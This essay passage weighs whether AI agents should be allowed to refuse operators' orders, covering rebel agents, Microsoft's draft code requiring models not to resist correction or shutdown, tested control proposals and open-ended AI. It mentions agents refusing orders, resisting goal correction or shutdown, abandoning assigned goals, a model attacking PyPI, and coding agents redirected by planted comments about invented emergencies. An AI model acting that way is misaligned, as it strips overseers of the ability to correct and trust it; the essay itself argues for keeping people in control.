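If the agent disagrees with an order only because it has better information, an objection is usually enough. The survey robot can report that its hull is leaking, and the team can withdraw the order to continue. Refusal makes a difference only if the team reads the report and repeats the order. In that case, one side is mistaken or the two want different things. Allowing the agent to refuse helps only if its judgment in such disputes is better than the operator's.

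There are good reasons to doubt that current agents would judge well which orders to refuse. Comments in the code made one of Saebo and colleagues' coding agents abandon legitimate instructions, and an attacker could plant comments about an invented emergency to make an agent rebel. A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, would also resist having a wrong goal corrected, so permission to refuse harmful orders could protect its designers' mistakes from correction.

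Coman and Aha have also discussed how rebel agents could use alternative narratives to justify their rebellion. Such a justification could help the operator decide whether the agent is right. But an agent that is good at justifying itself might talk an operator out of a correct order. Aha accepts that rebellion can increase or reduce trust.

Whether people stay in control after an agent refuses depends on what it does next. If the survey robot declines to cross a reef and waits for a reply, the team is still in control, but if it abandons the survey to guard the reef, it has replaced the team's goal with its own. Refusing to shut down would be worse, because the team could no longer correct any of the agent's other decisions. The case for rebel agents is therefore strongest when they only object, or when their refusal leaves the next decision to people.

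Microsoft takes a much stricter position in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026 for its own models. As Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, models must stay strictly within the bounds their operators request and may not expand their goals on their own. They must not resist correction, modification or shutdown by authorised people. If a model delegates work to other agents, those agents must follow safety limits at least as strict as its own. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules.

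Even this code does not require complete obedience. It prohibits models from assisting with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and neither users nor operators can override those prohibitions. A model that followed the code would refuse such orders for reasons that people had written down and could inspect, whereas a rebel agent would have to judge for itself whether its reasons were good enough.

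The drawback of the stricter approach is that the written reasons may be incomplete. A survey robot that followed Microsoft's code could report the trapped diver, but it apparently could not adopt the goal of freeing the diver unless its operators had included rescues in its task. The code would also stop it from abandoning its mission for a worse reason. Since people can correct a robot that does too little more easily than one that resists them, the stricter rule seems the better default, especially if operators approve emergency goals in advance.

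### Which proposals researchers have tested

| Proposal | What it governs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose framework | Goals a robot generates | Theory and an imagined scenario |
| Operator intent | Goals an agent adopts | A principle without a general method for checking goals |
| Pilot's power to overrule | Goals an agent keeps | Trials with fighter pilots in a simulator |
| Revocable mandate | When and how an assistant acts | Theory and proposed tests |
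| Controllers built from logic | Actions | Mathematical guarantees and simulations with two vehicles |
| Built-in directives, as in R-HTN | Actions | Simulations with no violations |
| Rebel agents | Orders an agent accepts | Theory, with demonstrations still in progress in 2018 |
| Microsoft's code | Goals and actions | A draft, intended to guide development from 2027 |

More evidence supports limits on an agent's actions than limits on its goals, probably because compliance with action limits is easier to check. Researchers can see whether a simulated vehicle entered a forbidden zone, but there is no comparable test for whether a new goal matches an operator's intent.

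Even the tested proposals have gaps in their evidence. The disaster simulations did not compare vehicles with and without logic-based controllers, so they do not show how much harm those controllers prevent. The tested systems also relied on planners with explicit models of their actions, whereas an agent based on a language model can write and run new programs, which would make it much harder for designers to specify everything it might do.

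### Whether to build such agents at all

Limits that prevent harm may also prevent useful discoveries. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses this tension in *open-ended* systems, which are meant to keep innovating as biological evolution does. Such a system might design new learning algorithms or, most ambitiously, an artificial general intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether people can control its creativity both productively and predictably, but they hope that research will lead to systems that are creative, useful and safe.

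Six of the island agents discovered that they could throw objects higher while jumping, which they could not have done if the researchers had allowed only known techniques. The model that attacked PyPI was also good at finding routes that nobody had planned. Designers want to prevent such damage without losing this ability, so they cannot simply prohibit unplanned behavior.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about control. It argues that an open-ended system's objectives can change over its lifetime and emerge from interactions between agents, models, tools and their environment, rather than being fixed and written by people. Guidance that works at first may therefore stop working, so people have to keep updating it.

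This argument is strongest for agents of the fourth degree, whose motives can change. It applies less directly to an agent like Voyager, whose standing instruction stays the same and which people can stop at any time. But needing constant guidance would be a serious problem for the survey robot, because nobody can update it when it is out of contact for weeks.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people increase as users hand over more control, and they oppose building fully autonomous agents. Their argument is persuasive wherever a person can easily stay in charge, as in most office work. It is harder to apply to a robot that nobody can reach, but even there designers can choose a limited set of goals and a safe default.

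*Is this machine playing?* argues that agents, like children, need more freedom to explore in suitable places, but should keep closely to their instructions everywhere else. A car on the road or a robot in a factory, for example, should not improvise. The paper proposes simulated playgrounds that isolate the agents and record everything they do, and warns that optimising agents for play alone could increase the risks of autonomy. The island used in the study was a working example, although the researchers had to improve its isolation after the early trials.

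Mitchell and colleagues could accept much of this, since an agent confined to a simulated island controls nothing that people depend on. It is harder to say what would happen once the agent leaves. The skills it learned might be useful elsewhere, but it might also keep a habit of setting its own goals. The island study did not test whether experienced agents follow instructions less strictly.

The proposal also depends on keeping the two settings separate. In Anthropic's security tests, Mythos 5 kept treating real systems as simulated. An agent that had learned to improvise in a playground could make the same error, so the barriers around it must work even when it mistakes one setting for the other.
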